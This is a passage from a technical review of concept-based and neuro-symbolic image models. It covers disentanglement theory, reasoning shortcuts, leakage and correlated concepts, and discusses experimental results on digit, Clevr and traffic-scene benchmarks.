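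Impossible combinations do no harm, although they look the same as missing ones in the formula. No image shows a light that is both red and green, so it doesn't matter what an extractor would output for one. If every light were either red or green, each concept would be the opposite of the other, and no image could reveal whether an output tracked "red" or "not green". There would be nothing to disentangle, and it would make more sense to treat the two as one concept with two values. Similarly, the 112 attributes of the bird photographs form 28 groups of mutually exclusive values, such as wing colours, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* corrects a whole group at a time.

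Knowing that a combination is impossible can help to separate other concepts. Marconato and colleagues suggest giving the head the rule that a light cannot be both red and green. If the green-light output is correct, an extractor that swaps pedestrians and red lights will break this rule whenever a pedestrian crosses at a green light, because it will label the light as both colours. The rule doesn't exclude the swap if pedestrians in the data cross only at red lights. The survey lists no experiments that tested this remedy, and it notes that no extra rule can be added for some tasks, such as adding digits.

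### Learning separate factors from images alone

Much of the theory of disentanglement concerns models that have neither labels nor a rule. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each image into a few numbers, called latent variables, and learns to rebuild the image from them. Its prior, the distribution that the latent variables should follow, usually treats them as independent. Researchers hope that each latent variable will represent one factor of the images, such as the size or colour of an object.

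Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that images alone cannot guarantee this. Suppose there are at least two true factors $z_1, \dots, z_d$, and that they are independent, with a density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, but

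$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j$$

Each new variable depends on every true factor, so the new variables are completely entangled. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, for example, so do

$$\frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

A decoder that undoes this mixing produces the same images with the same probabilities. A learner trained only on images therefore cannot identify the true pair, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that infinite data would not change this.

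The theorem assumes continuous, independent factors and a learner with no built-in preference for the true factors. Real images may have structure that a suitable method can exploit, so disentanglement may still succeed in practice. But after training more than 12,000 models, Locatello and colleagues could not identify the well-disentangled ones without labels. They expect a similar theorem to hold for dependent factors but did not prove one.

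Yes-or-no concepts can have the same problem. If $a$ and $b$ are independent and each equals 1 half the time, the same is true of $a$ and "$a$ differs from $b$". This particular replacement for $b$ fails at other frequencies, so the theorem does not carry over to yes-or-no concepts in general.

#### Dependent factors and an independent prior

An entangled model can fit the images as well as a disentangled one when the factors are independent, and better when they are dependent. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) proved the dependent case in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* for models with a fixed prior that makes the latent variables independent. Their proof assumes that a smooth, invertible function with a smooth inverse can turn the distribution of the true factors into that prior. When the factors are dependent, such a model can match the distribution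 of the images exactly if and only if its latent variables are entangled.

Their example is body height and foot length. A disentangled model with an independent prior would produce tall people with small feet far too often. If the two factors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, and each image shows both clearly, the best disentangled model falls short of the optimum by the information that the factors share:

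$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 - 0.8^2) \approx 0.74 \text{ bits per image}$$

An entangled model can avoid this loss by using one variable for overall size and another for foot size relative to height, which are independent and so fit the prior. VAEs learn by maximising a lower bound on the likelihood of the images, and Träuble and colleagues conclude that VAEs may be biased against disentanglement when factors are correlated.

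This result depends on the prior. If the prior allowed height and foot length to be correlated, a disentangled model could fit the images perfectly, although entangled models could fit them equally well. The result also requires two separate factors. If height determined foot length exactly, the two would amount to a single number, which no smooth invertible function could turn into two independent variables.

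#### Factorised support

*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) proposes a weaker condition than independence. All combinations of the values that the latent variables take should occur, but with any frequencies:

$$\mathrm{supp}(z) = \mathrm{supp}(z_1) \times \dots \times \mathrm{supp}(z_d)$$

For each pair of latent variables, the training method penalises the Hausdorff distance between the combinations of values that occur and the full set of combinations. This is the largest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other.

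Suppose two factors each range from 0 to 1, so that their combinations fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees entangles the factors and turns the square into a diamond. The ranges of the two new variables span a larger square with empty corners, and the Hausdorff distance rises from 0 to 0.5. Correlation between the original factors does not affect this, as long as data at least occasionally fall in every part of the original square. The paper reports that adding this penalty to existing methods gave relative improvements in disentanglement of more than 60%.

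The condition does not exclude every entangled solution. Two normally distributed factors can take any value, so their combinations fill the plane both before and after a rotation, and the condition holds in both cases. With two yes-or-no concepts, it still holds if the four scenes swap labels, because all four combinations still occur.

The condition can also exclude the correct solution. If red lights and pedestrians always appear together, only two of the four combinations occur. An extractor that reports both concepts correctly then violates the condition, while one that combines them in a single output and keeps the other output constant satisfies it. The method therefore suits data where some combinations are rare, but it can be harmful when combinations are missing or impossible.

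Träuble and colleagues investigate two ways of adding the missing information. One corrects a trained model using a small number of labels. The other trains on pairs of images that differ in only some of their factors, such as neighbouring video frames. For example, a dashcam might record the light turning green while someone is still on the crossing, which would supply the missing scene. Such pairs may be impossible to obtain for personal attributes such as race, which experimenters cannot change.

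Concept-based models usually learn from more than images. Concept labels specify what each output should mean, and a rule excludes any map that gives the wrong task labels. The impossibility theorem therefore does not apply directly to these models. Träuble's result does not either, unless the model must also reproduce the distribution of its images with an independent prior.

### How a head chooses between correlated concepts

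Concept labels can make an extractor right in every frame without determining which concepts the head uses. Suppose the data contains only empty roads and frames with both hazards. A linear head computes

$$s = w_r\, r + w_p\, p - 0.5$$

from the red-light concept $r$ and the pedestrian concept $p$, and the car stops if $s$ is above 0. Since $r$ and $p$ are always equal, only the sum of the weights affects the result. All the heads in this table therefore make the same decisions on the training data, but they differ as soon as a hazard appears alone.

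| $w_r$ | $w_p$ | Red light only | Pedestrian only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | stop | go |
| 0 | 1 | go | stop |
| 2 | −1 | stop | go |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | undecided ($s = 0$) | undecided ($s = 0$) |

A standard penalty on the squared weights would favour the last head, which is exactly on the borderline in both new scenes. In the third head, seeing a pedestrian counts against stopping. These weights reflect an arbitrary choice made during training, so reading them as an explanation would be misleading.

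If each hazard occasionally appears without the other, unlimited data would determine the weights, but a small sample gives only rough estimates. In linear regression with two inputs whose correlation is $\rho$, the variance of each estimated weight is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times what it would be without correlation. In the earlier example, where the hazards differ in two frames out of 1,000, the correlation is 0.996 and the variance is about 125 times as large. A fixed rule avoids this problem, but the extractor can still detect pedestrians using the traffic light.

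### Independence given the image

Many neuro-symbolic predictors assume that concepts are independent once the image is known. The extractor predicts each concept separately, and the model multiplies the probabilities:

$$p(C_1, \dots, C_k \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(C_i \mid x)$$

The assumption allows the concepts to be correlated across the data. It only limits how the model can be uncertain about a single image. An extractor that predicts every image's concepts correctly and with certainty satisfies the equation, and its outputs are exactly as correlated as the true concepts.

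It also greatly reduces the computation needed for prediction. For the 21 concepts in the real dashcam images, the extractor outputs only 21 probabilities instead of one for each of about two million combinations.

The limitation matters when an image does not show every concept. Suppose a van hides both the traffic light and the crossing. Each hazard is present half of the time, and the two are both present or both absent in 80% of cases. The correct probabilities are then 0.4 for both, 0.4 for neither and 0.1 for each hazard alone, so the probability that the car must stop is 0.6. An extractor that assigns each hazard its correct probability of 0.5 but treats them as independent gives "neither" a probability of 0.25, and so stopping a probability of 0.75. Because the image shows neither the light nor the crossing, the hazards remain dependent given the image, and the model cannot represent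 that dependence.

#### Awareness of shortcuts

Shortcuts can create the same kind of uncertainty even when the image is clear. Marconato and colleagues describe a model as aware of its shortcuts if it predicts the labels correctly but is uncertain about the concepts that the labels don't determine. In their example, a model predicts whether two handwritten bits differ, which it can also do if it reads each 0 as 1 and each 1 as 0. For an image of 1 followed by 0, an aware model should therefore give (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of 0.5 each.

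A model with independent concepts cannot do this. If it reads the first bit as 1 with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$, the probability that they differ is

$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q$$

This equals 1 only if one of the two probabilities is 1 and the other is 0. The model can therefore predict the label with certainty only if it also predicts the concepts with certainty, even though the labels don't determine which probability should be 1 and which should be 0. Training on labels alone thus encourages unjustified confidence in the concept predictions.

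The driving rule is less strict, because a model can assign probability 1 to a red light and an intermediate probability to a pedestrian, and still assign probability 1 to stopping. But it cannot assign probability 1 to at least one hazard being present without assigning probability 1 to a particular hazard. According to the survey, van Krieken and colleagues (2025) proved that, for most rules, the independence assumption prevents models from being aware of their shortcuts.

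A model that assumes independent concepts can still be accurate. When the image determines every concept, the correct extractor does not need to represent uncertainty, so the independence assumption does not exclude it. The disagreement is about whether a model that has learned the wrong concepts can give a useful warning.

#### Ensembles and diffusion models

BEARS keeps the independence assumption within each extractor but averages the outputs of several extractors. If one extractor outputs (1, 0) for the two bits and another outputs (0, 1), their average gives each pair a probability of 0.5 and still predicts the label with certainty. People can then annotate only the concepts on which the extractors differ, and Marconato and colleagues report that this reduced the number of annotations needed.

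NeSyDM, a method by van Krieken and colleagues (2026), uses a single diffusion model instead. It starts with all the concepts hidden and reveals them over several steps, each based on the image and the concepts already revealed. For the two bits, it might reveal the first as 1 or 0 with equal probability. The next step can then give the second bit the opposite value with certainty. Each step treats the concepts it reveals as independent, so the model can still use efficient methods for applying the rule, but the sequence of steps can represent dependence. If the model revealed both bits in one step, it could not represent the dependence between them.

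The survey reports that NeSyDM matched or improved on BEARS in how well its confidence reflected its accuracy, and in concept accuracy on unfamiliar data. NeSyDM also doesn't require choosing an ensemble size. However, the survey shares authors with both methods.

Neither method adds combinations of concepts that are missing from the data. If red lights and pedestrians always appear together, all 16 maps that fit the concept labels agree on every frame, so even an ensemble containing all of them would show no disagreement. Its members could disagree only when a pedestrian appeared without a red light, and only if they had learned to treat that scene differently from one another.

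Both methods also encourage the model to spread its concept predictions, which can bias them when concepts are correlated. A simpler remedy in the survey maximises the entropy of the model's average prediction over a batch of images, which pushes the model to predict every combination of concepts equally often. For two concepts, the maximum is 2 bits. If two balanced concepts agree in 80% of frames, a faithful extractor reaches only 1.72 bits, so the penalty would push it to predict the rarer combinations too often.

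### Whether leakage is a fault

Correlation also encourages extractors to leak, because guessing one concept from another can make the concept scores more accurate. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that models often need some leakage, though most research treats it as a fault. Its author, Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, has worked both on measuring leakage, including the oracle impurity score, and on models that permit it, including concept embedding models.

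The argument starts from incomplete concept lists. The image contains information about the label that these lists lack, so $I(Y; X \mid C) > 0$, and an accurate model needs some way to use this information. Longer lists take a lot of work to build, and nobody can foresee every concept that a future task will need.

The paper calls leakage benign if it supplies the missing information without interfering with the concepts. It divides each concept's representation $\hat C_i$ into a part $\bar C_i$, which changes when someone corrects the concept, and a remainder $R_i$. Benign leakage has to meet two conditions:

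$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

$$I(Y; \bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

Here $R$ contains all the remainders, and the subscript $-i$ means all the concepts except $i$. The first condition, sufficiency, requires the remainders to contain all the information about the label that the concepts lack. The second, localisation, requires $\bar C_i$ to contribute as much information about the label as the true concept would.

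To encourage sufficiency, the paper adds the label loss that the model incurs when someone has corrected all its concepts. If corrections replace only the $\bar C_i$ and the head is flexible enough, the lowest possible value of this loss is

$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the model, so minimising the loss maximises the useful information in the remainders. The paper does not prove a similar result for localisation, but suggests that networks will tend to achieve it because reading a concept from the place where corrections appear is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere.

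The main test uses the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 attributes. A leaky model with 500 additional outputs that no annotation constrained identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM. Their concept AUCs were almost the same, at 93.7% and 93.9%. For each species, the paper also compared the five largest weights in the two heads. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, close to the 4.5 for two CBMs that differed only in their random starting weights. Without the added loss, the overlap was 2.0.

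The paper concludes that common measures do not show the leaky model to be less interpretable. But these measures do not address the critics' main concern, that users can no longer reconstruct a prediction from the concepts. The two models must give different answers for at least a quarter of the birds, probably because of the 500 unnamed outputs. Many small weights on those outputs can together outweigh the five largest weights, so a similar top five does not mean that the listed concepts determine the answer.

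The paper replies that when the list is incomplete, a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either. This confuses explaining a model's prediction with explaining the correct answer. The listed concepts don't cover everything that distinguishes the species, but they fully explain what such a model predicts, even when it is wrong. Whether a complete explanation is worth a loss of 26 percentage points depends on the use. Someone sorting holiday photographs would probably prefer the leaky model, while someone investigating why a car failed to stop may need the complete explanation.

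Correlated concepts also weaken the definition of benign leakage. If red lights and pedestrians always appear together, the pedestrian concept adds no information about the label once the light is known, so the right-hand side of the localisation condition is zero. A model can satisfy the condition if its head ignores the pedestrian score or if that score merely copies the light. Researchers would need frames that contain a red light or a pedestrian but not both to find out whether the leakage was benign.

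The critics' remaining objection is about safety, because leakage may let a head learn to rely on a coincidence in the training data, such as the water behind most ducks, without any sign in the concept scores. The paper accepts this concern as legitimate, on the grounds that neural networks of every kind learn such coincidences. It also cites Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) as evidence that leakage can make corrections much less effective when test images differ from the training data.

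## Experiments with and without disentanglement

With generated data, researchers know the true concepts behind every input and can choose which combinations appear in training, so they can measure how often a model learns the wrong concepts.

### XOR and sums of two digits

Marconato and colleagues made the most direct comparison in 2023, on two tasks whose training data contained every combination of concepts. One was three-bit XOR. The other was MNIST-Addition, in which a model sees two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. They tested three neuro-symbolic predictors:

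- DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that give a label.
- Logic Tensor Networks penalise violations of the rule, which they express in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true.
- The Semantic Loss also penalises violations but measures them with probabilities. In these experiments, a small extra network computed the label from the concept scores.

Poor training can also produce wrong concepts, so the researchers kept only models that had learned the labels almost perfectly. They trained each predictor from different starting weights until they had 30 models with a likelihood of at least 0.95, then measured how many had learned a shortcut.

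| | XOR, ordinary | XOR, disentangled | Addition, ordinary | Addition, disentangled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 100% | 0% | 96.7% | 0% |
| Semantic Loss | 100% | 0% | 82.9% | 0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

(A share of 82.9% is impossible with exactly 30 models. It would fit 29 out of 35.)

The researchers built disentanglement into the architecture. In the ordinary addition models, one network read both digits as a single wide image and output both concepts. In the disentangled models, a single network read each digit separately. The XOR models received the true bits instead of images. Their ordinary extractor was a small network that took all three bits together, and their disentangled extractor was a linear layer with a weight and a bias, which the paper analyses as one map applied to every bit.

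The disentangled models also shared one extractor across concepts, so they differed from the ordinary models in two ways. For addition, sharing doesn't change which mappings fit. Without sharing, if one network read every first digit as one too high, another would have to read every second digit as one too low, and neither can do this for all ten digits. For XOR, three shortcuts would remain without sharing, so the 0% result depends on the shared extractor. Sharing is natural for digits, but a car can't use one unchanged detector for both pedestrians and red lights.

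These zeros mainly confirm the proofs. The results for ordinary addition models are more informative about training. About $5 \times 10^{78}$ mappings fit the sums, so a model that picked one at random would almost never learn the right digits. Training found them far more often than that, in one of the 30 DeepProbLog models and about 17% of the Semantic Loss models.

### Sixteen pairs of digits

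For their version of MNIST-EvenOdd, Marconato and colleagues then kept only 16 of the 100 ordered pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Every model again processed one digit at a time with a shared network. Averaged over ten runs, label F1 was between 85% and 99%, but concept F1 was at most 0.3%.

Guessing randomly among the ten digits would give a concept F1 of about 10%. The models did worse because the sums link the digits, so a model that misreads one even digit must misread all five even digits to get the sums right, and the same holds for the odd digits. Of the 36 mappings that fit the sums, one is correct, ten get half of the digits right and the other 25 get none right.

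The confusion matrices for the DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks runs with the best label scores show that each run predicted only three digits. Only two of the 36 mappings use three digits. One maps 0 and 5 to 2, 1, 2, 6 and 7 to 4, and 3, 4, 8 and 9 to 6. The other uses only 3, 5 and 7. This suggests that training favours mappings that merge many digits, even when few such mappings exist.

The next table shows the results of adding other remedies to the disentangled models: reconstruction, an entropy penalty that encourages equal use of all ten digits, and concept labels for the digits 4 and 9. Each cell gives label F1, then concept F1, in per cent.

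| Added remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 75.4 / 0.2 | 99.6 / 0.1 | 97.9 / 38.1 |
| Reconstruction and concept labels | 84.0 / 1.9 | 99.3 / 61.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
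| Entropy and concept labels | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

In theory, labels for 4 and 9 are enough on their own, but the best DeepProbLog run with these labels failed to fit them and still misread the 4s and 9s. In Logic Tensor Networks, the concept labels interfered with the rest of the training, and the researchers gave them a weight of only 0.01. The best Semantic Loss run read the 4s and 9s correctly. Getting two digits out of ten right gives a concept F1 of about 20%, close to the average of 21.5%. The extra network in Semantic Loss can compute the right sum from wrong digits, so reading a 4 correctly doesn't force the model to correct the 6 next to it.

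Reconstruction and entropy both discourage the model from merging digits. If they worked perfectly, they would leave only two mappings, the correct one and one that swaps each digit with the digit five away from it (0 with 5, 1 with 6 and so on). Labels for 4 and 9 rule out the swap. That may be why entropy and concept labels worked so well together in two of the predictors, although each method used alone had failed in at least one of those two.

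The researchers chose the training settings first by label F1, as is usual for these models, and then by how well the model satisfied the added remedy. On this task, label F1 hardly helps to find models with good concepts. Among the Semantic Loss models, label F1 stayed between 99.3% and 99.6%, while concept F1 ranged from 0.1% to 61.5%.

#### Predicting sums and products together

The researchers used MNIST-AddMul to test whether a second task can replace concept labels. They trained models on the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3) to predict the sum, the product or both. With sums alone, concept F1 averaged over runs never exceeded 0.1%. With products alone, it was 38% for DeepProbLog, 76% for the Semantic Loss and 78% for Logic Tensor Networks. The last two methods never read a 2 correctly, a digit that the products do not determine. Their scores are therefore close to the best we could expect,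 which is three of the four digits right. DeepProbLog's best run recognised only 0, as would happen if a model misread 2 and also swapped 1 and 3.

When the models predicted sums and products together, concept F1 rose to at least 98% for all three methods. This was the only remedy that worked for every method in these digit experiments, and it required no concept labels. But the two tasks happen to be informative about different digits, and a second task for real images may not help as much.

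### Five architectures in 2024

With rsbench, Bortolotti and colleagues extended the tests to models without built-in rules. They trained a CBM, a black-box network and a CLIP-based classifier alongside DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks. The CBM received a few concept labels, and the other models received none. The researchers estimated the concepts of the black-box network and the CLIP-based classifier with TCAV, which can add noise. These results come from older models and don't show what current vision-and-language models can do.

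The table gives label F1 followed by concept F1, both averaged over ten runs. SDD-OIA is the set of rendered traffic scenes. Its last column gives label F1 when the car becomes an ambulance.

| | EvenOdd | Kand-Logic | SDD-OIA | Ambulance, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.87 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.77 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.46 | 0.72 |
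| CBM | 0.89 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Black box | 0.57 / 0.07 | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.44 | 0.47 |
| CLIP | 0.62 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.90 / 0.43 | 0.81 |

None of the models had a concept F1 above 0.61. On EvenOdd, Logic Tensor Networks had an average concept collapse of 0.70, which is the value for a model that uses three of the ten digits, as in the earlier experiments. The collapse varied very little between runs.

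The CBM had a much higher concept F1 on EvenOdd, 0.44, but the researchers had given it concept labels for 3, 4, 8 and 9. Recognising only those four digits would give about 0.40, so the concept labels seem to have helped little with the other digits. As with the Semantic Loss, a learned layer computed the task label.

#### Correct concepts with wrong labels

In Kand-Logic, each input consists of several small pictures, each containing three objects. Each object is a square, triangle or circle, in red, blue or yellow. The label is positive if all the pictures follow the same pattern, for example if each contains exactly two objects of the same colour.

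The CBM, by contrast, did worse on labels than on concepts in this task, with a label F1 of 0.36 and a concept F1 of 0.59. If positive and negative inputs were equally common, a model that always gave the same answer would have a label F1 of 0.33. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the low score to the linear head, which cannot express a rule that compares objects with each other. Better concepts alone would therefore not have solved the task.

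The other models had concept scores between 0.25 and 0.35, about what random guessing would give with three colours and three shapes, all equally common. Disentangling would not necessarily have raised these scores. The rule depends only on which objects match, so a model can rename the colours, rename the shapes and swap colours with shapes, and still fit every label. This gives 3! × 3! × 2 = 72 disentangled mappings, only one of which has the right names.

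#### From car to ambulance

Changing the traffic rules reduced label F1 in all five models, by 9 points for CLIP and 46 points for the black box. Models with higher concept F1 did not always have higher label F1. The CBM had the highest concept F1 but the lowest label F1 in the ambulance test, and Logic Tensor Networks did better than DeepProbLog despite slightly worse concepts.

There are two plausible reasons for this. The CBM was already poor at predicting labels under the original rules, so its low ambulance score is partly due to its head. Mean concept F1 also weights all 21 concepts equally, while the ambulance rule depends heavily on a few, such as whether a pedestrian is in the road. The experiment shows that label predictions can fail when the rules change, but it doesn't show how much of the failure came from entangled concepts.

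### When the model also learns the head

In 2025, Bortolotti and colleagues tested models that also had to learn the rule. These models all processed digits or objects one at a time, so the experiments show what happens when this form of disentanglement is already in place. The models included a CBM without concept labels; a self-explaining neural network (SENN), which also learns to reconstruct its input; Deep Symbolic Learning (DSL), which learns its rule as a truth table; and a variant of DSL that uses probabilities instead of fuzzy logic. Bortolotti and colleagues compared them with DeepProbLog, which is given the correct rule.

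On MNIST-Addition, the CBM had a label F1 of 0.98 and a concept F1 of 0.99 after matching. Its head also learned to add, with an F1(β) of 1.00, so the CBM recovered both the digits and the rule from sums alone. This agrees with the proof that the task has no joint shortcuts when a shared network processes both digits.

The researchers then kept the digits but trained the models to predict only the parity of the sum (whether it was odd or even).

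| | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse | F1(β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, with the correct rule | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 | – |
| CBM | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| SENN | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| DSL | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| DSL with probabilities | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The CBM's concept F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.09, although the model still processed each digit separately. This comparison is the clearest evidence from these experiments that separate processing does not ensure accurate concepts.

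The two DSL models had a collapse of 0.80, which means that they used only two of the ten digits, presumably one for all even digits and one for all odd ones. Each of these two digits would then have a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/5, which gives an F1 of 1/3. The other eight digits would have an F1 of 0, making the average 0.067, which matches the reported 0.07.

Such a model is disentangled under the 2023 definition, since each output depends on only one digit. The 2025 definition also requires a reversible transformation, which this model lacks because an output of "even" could come from either a 2 or an 8. The choice of definition therefore determines whether these models count as evidence against disentanglement or as models that never achieved it.

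Averaging several extractors did not solve the problem either. A version of BEARS with a learned head had a concept F1 of 0.30 and an F1(β) of 0.36.

#### Labels for the concepts, the head or both

The researchers also used the biased parity task, whose training data contains no even digit followed by an odd one. They trained a CBM with labels for every concept, with examples for the head that pair true concepts with their correct labels, or with both. The table shows label F1.

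| Extra supervision | Pairs like those in training | Even–odd pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Head only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concepts only | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Concepts and head | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Only the combination worked, because each kind of supervision constrains just one part of the model.

Even with both kinds of supervision, the heads were less reliable than they appeared from the label predictions. F1(β) on even–odd pairs averaged 0.69 and varied widely between runs. Some heads therefore made mistakes with the true concepts that they did not make with the extractor's scores, so correcting the concepts by hand could make such a model's label predictions worse.

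The remedies from 2023 also worked less well here. On the ordinary parity task, concept labels improved all the scores, but reconstruction and entropy did not further improve the concepts or the head. Contrastive learning, which trains the model to give altered copies of an image similar concepts, reduced collapse without improving concept F1. Entropy had helped on EvenOdd because two concept labels were enough to identify each digit once the model stopped merging digits. With parity, a model can use all ten digits and still swap any even digit with another even digit.

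#### Objects with several attributes

The 2025 study also used Clevr scenes, which contain rendered objects that vary in shape, colour and other attributes. DeepProbLog, the CBM and the probabilistic version of DSL all had a label F1 of 0.99. Their concept F1 scores were 0.25, 0.19 and 0.22, so even DeepProbLog, which was given the correct rule, got most concepts wrong. The learned heads of the CBM and DSL had an F1(β) of 0.01, worse than guessing among the three classes.

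Processing each object separately prevents the model from mixing up two objects, but not from confusing an object's colour with its shape. Digit tasks do not reveal this problem because each image has only one concept. Many concepts in real images are more like the attributes in Clevr, because they describe the same object or occupy the same part of the image.

### One labelled image per concept

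Recent work has combined a rule with a very small number of concept labels. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, gave their model one labelled image of each digit. They made altered copies of the image, passed these through a network that turns images into vectors, and averaged the results into a prototype $\bar z_c$ for digit $c$. For a new image $x$ with vector $f(x)$, the probability of each digit depends on how close its prototype is:

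$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(-\lVert f(x) - \bar z_c\rVert^2\big)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\big(-\lVert f(x) - \bar z_{c'}\rVert^2\big)}$$

The model also stores a list of the digit pairs that give each sum. An image pair labelled 10 has nine possible digit pairs, from (1, 9) to (9, 1). The model gives the most weight to pairs that resemble the prototypes, and training moves its predictions towards the weighted average of the possible pairs. If the images show a 4 and a 6, the prototypes should favour (4, 6) over (3, 7), even though both pairs add up to 10. This method is called Soft-PNet.

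They compared it with soft grounding, a 2023 method by Li and colleagues that explores possible digit pairs without prototypes, and with a 2025 method by Andolfi and Giunchiglia that combines prototypes with the Semantic Loss. In EvenOdd, all the models were trained on same-parity pairs and tested on mixed-parity pairs. The other tasks were Kand-Logic and Visual Sudoku, in which a model learns from 300 boards of handwritten digits whether a 4 × 4 board is valid. Each table cell gives concept accuracy and then label accuracy, in per cent.

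| | EvenOdd | Visual Sudoku | Kand-Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft grounding | 27.3 / 5.1 | 31.8 / 75.8 | – |
| Prototypes with Semantic Loss | 85.4 / 73.8 | 98.8 / 91.2 | 91.5 / 83.8 |
| Soft-PNet | 96.4 / 93.0 | 98.6 / 89.8 | 90.3 / 81.6 |

On EvenOdd, Soft-PNet's accuracy on sums is what we would expect from its accuracy on digits, since $0.964^2 \approx 0.93$. Its sums were right when it classified both digits correctly, even for combinations absent from training. The older prototype method was less stable, with a standard deviation of 17 points in digit accuracy across ten runs, because some runs still ended in shortcuts.

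On Kand-Logic, the two prototype methods had concept F1 scores of 82% and 79%, compared with 25% for DeepProbLog in the rsbench experiments. The labelled images show which colour is red and which shape is a square, information that the rule does not provide. The improvement comes from a small amount of concept supervision, so it is not evidence that disentangling alone would work. Ten labelled images can teach a network something about digits, so a model trained on them without the sums would have been a useful comparison.

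#### What the prototypes contributed

Galván-López and colleagues also tested their method on the Sudoku task with parts removed. Reducing the list of candidate boards to one lowered digit accuracy from 98.6% to 73.0% and board F1 from 88% to 3%. Removing the prototypes had a smaller effect, lowering digit accuracy to 90.0% and board F1 to 32%, although they conclude that it did the most damage.

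A digit accuracy of 90% without prototypes is surprising, because swapping all the 1s and 2s on a board doesn't change whether it is valid. The model cannot learn which digit is which from validity labels alone, so this version probably still used the labelled images in another part of its training.

Neither change seems to have brought back a reasoning shortcut; the reduced models had become worse at reading digits. A board has 16 digits, so a model with 90% digit accuracy would read only about 18% of boards without a mistake. If half of the boards are valid and a misread board nearly always looks invalid, the model should classify about 59% of boards correctly, close to the reported 59.9%. Soft grounding, by contrast, classified 76% of boards correctly while reading only 32% of digits correctly, so it had learned to judge boards from the wrong digits.

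### Penalising correlation between attributes

Models need another form of disentanglement when several concepts describe the same object. Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel (2026), in *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual reasoning*, divide each object's vector into blocks for size, shape, colour and material. Their model, D-OCB, penalises correlations between the blocks while learning to reconstruct the image and predict the available concept labels. They then freeze the extractor and let a separate program learn the rule.

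On 70,000 Clevr images, a version with a pretrained image network had a mean concept accuracy of 77.1% when 1% of the images had concept labels, and 93.8% when 15% had them. The closest competitor, which also reconstructed its input, had 75.3% and 89.2%. Colour was the hardest attribute, with accuracies of only 36.7% and 84.6%, so the mean did not reflect the large difference between concepts.

The researchers also used CLEVR-Hans3, where particular shapes and colours occur together in the training images but not in the test images. With 5% of the concept labels, D-OCB and its rule learner classified 98.2% of the training images and 97.0% of the test images correctly. A standard image network's accuracy fell from 100% on the training images to 70.3% on the test images. With 1% of the labels, D-OCB averaged 71.2% on the test images, and its runs varied by about 18 points.

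Tiwari and colleagues credit this robustness to separating perception from reasoning, but that is not the only way to avoid the gap. αILP, which they list as trained end to end, used concept labels for all the data and had an accuracy of 97.5% on both training and test images.

The results also don't isolate the effect of the correlation penalty. D-OCB differs from its closest competitor in how it adds noise to the blocks, and it moves capacity from easy concepts to difficult ones during training. On CLEVR-Hans3, the penalty conflicts to some extent with correlations in the training data. If cubes are usually grey, accurate shape and colour scores will be correlated, and removing that correlation could make the scores less accurate. The concept labels may have prevented this.

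Tiwari and colleagues also tried D-OCB on photographs of skin lesions. With labels for 15% of the images, its mean concept accuracy was 73.4%, about 20 points lower than on Clevr. The concepts were the diagnosis, the lesion's location on the body, and the patient's age and sex. A photograph of a lesion may not show the patient's age or sex, however well a model separates its concepts. Digit images and rendered scenes avoid this problem because their designers can make every concept visible and record its value without error.

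## Experiments that vary the correlation between concepts

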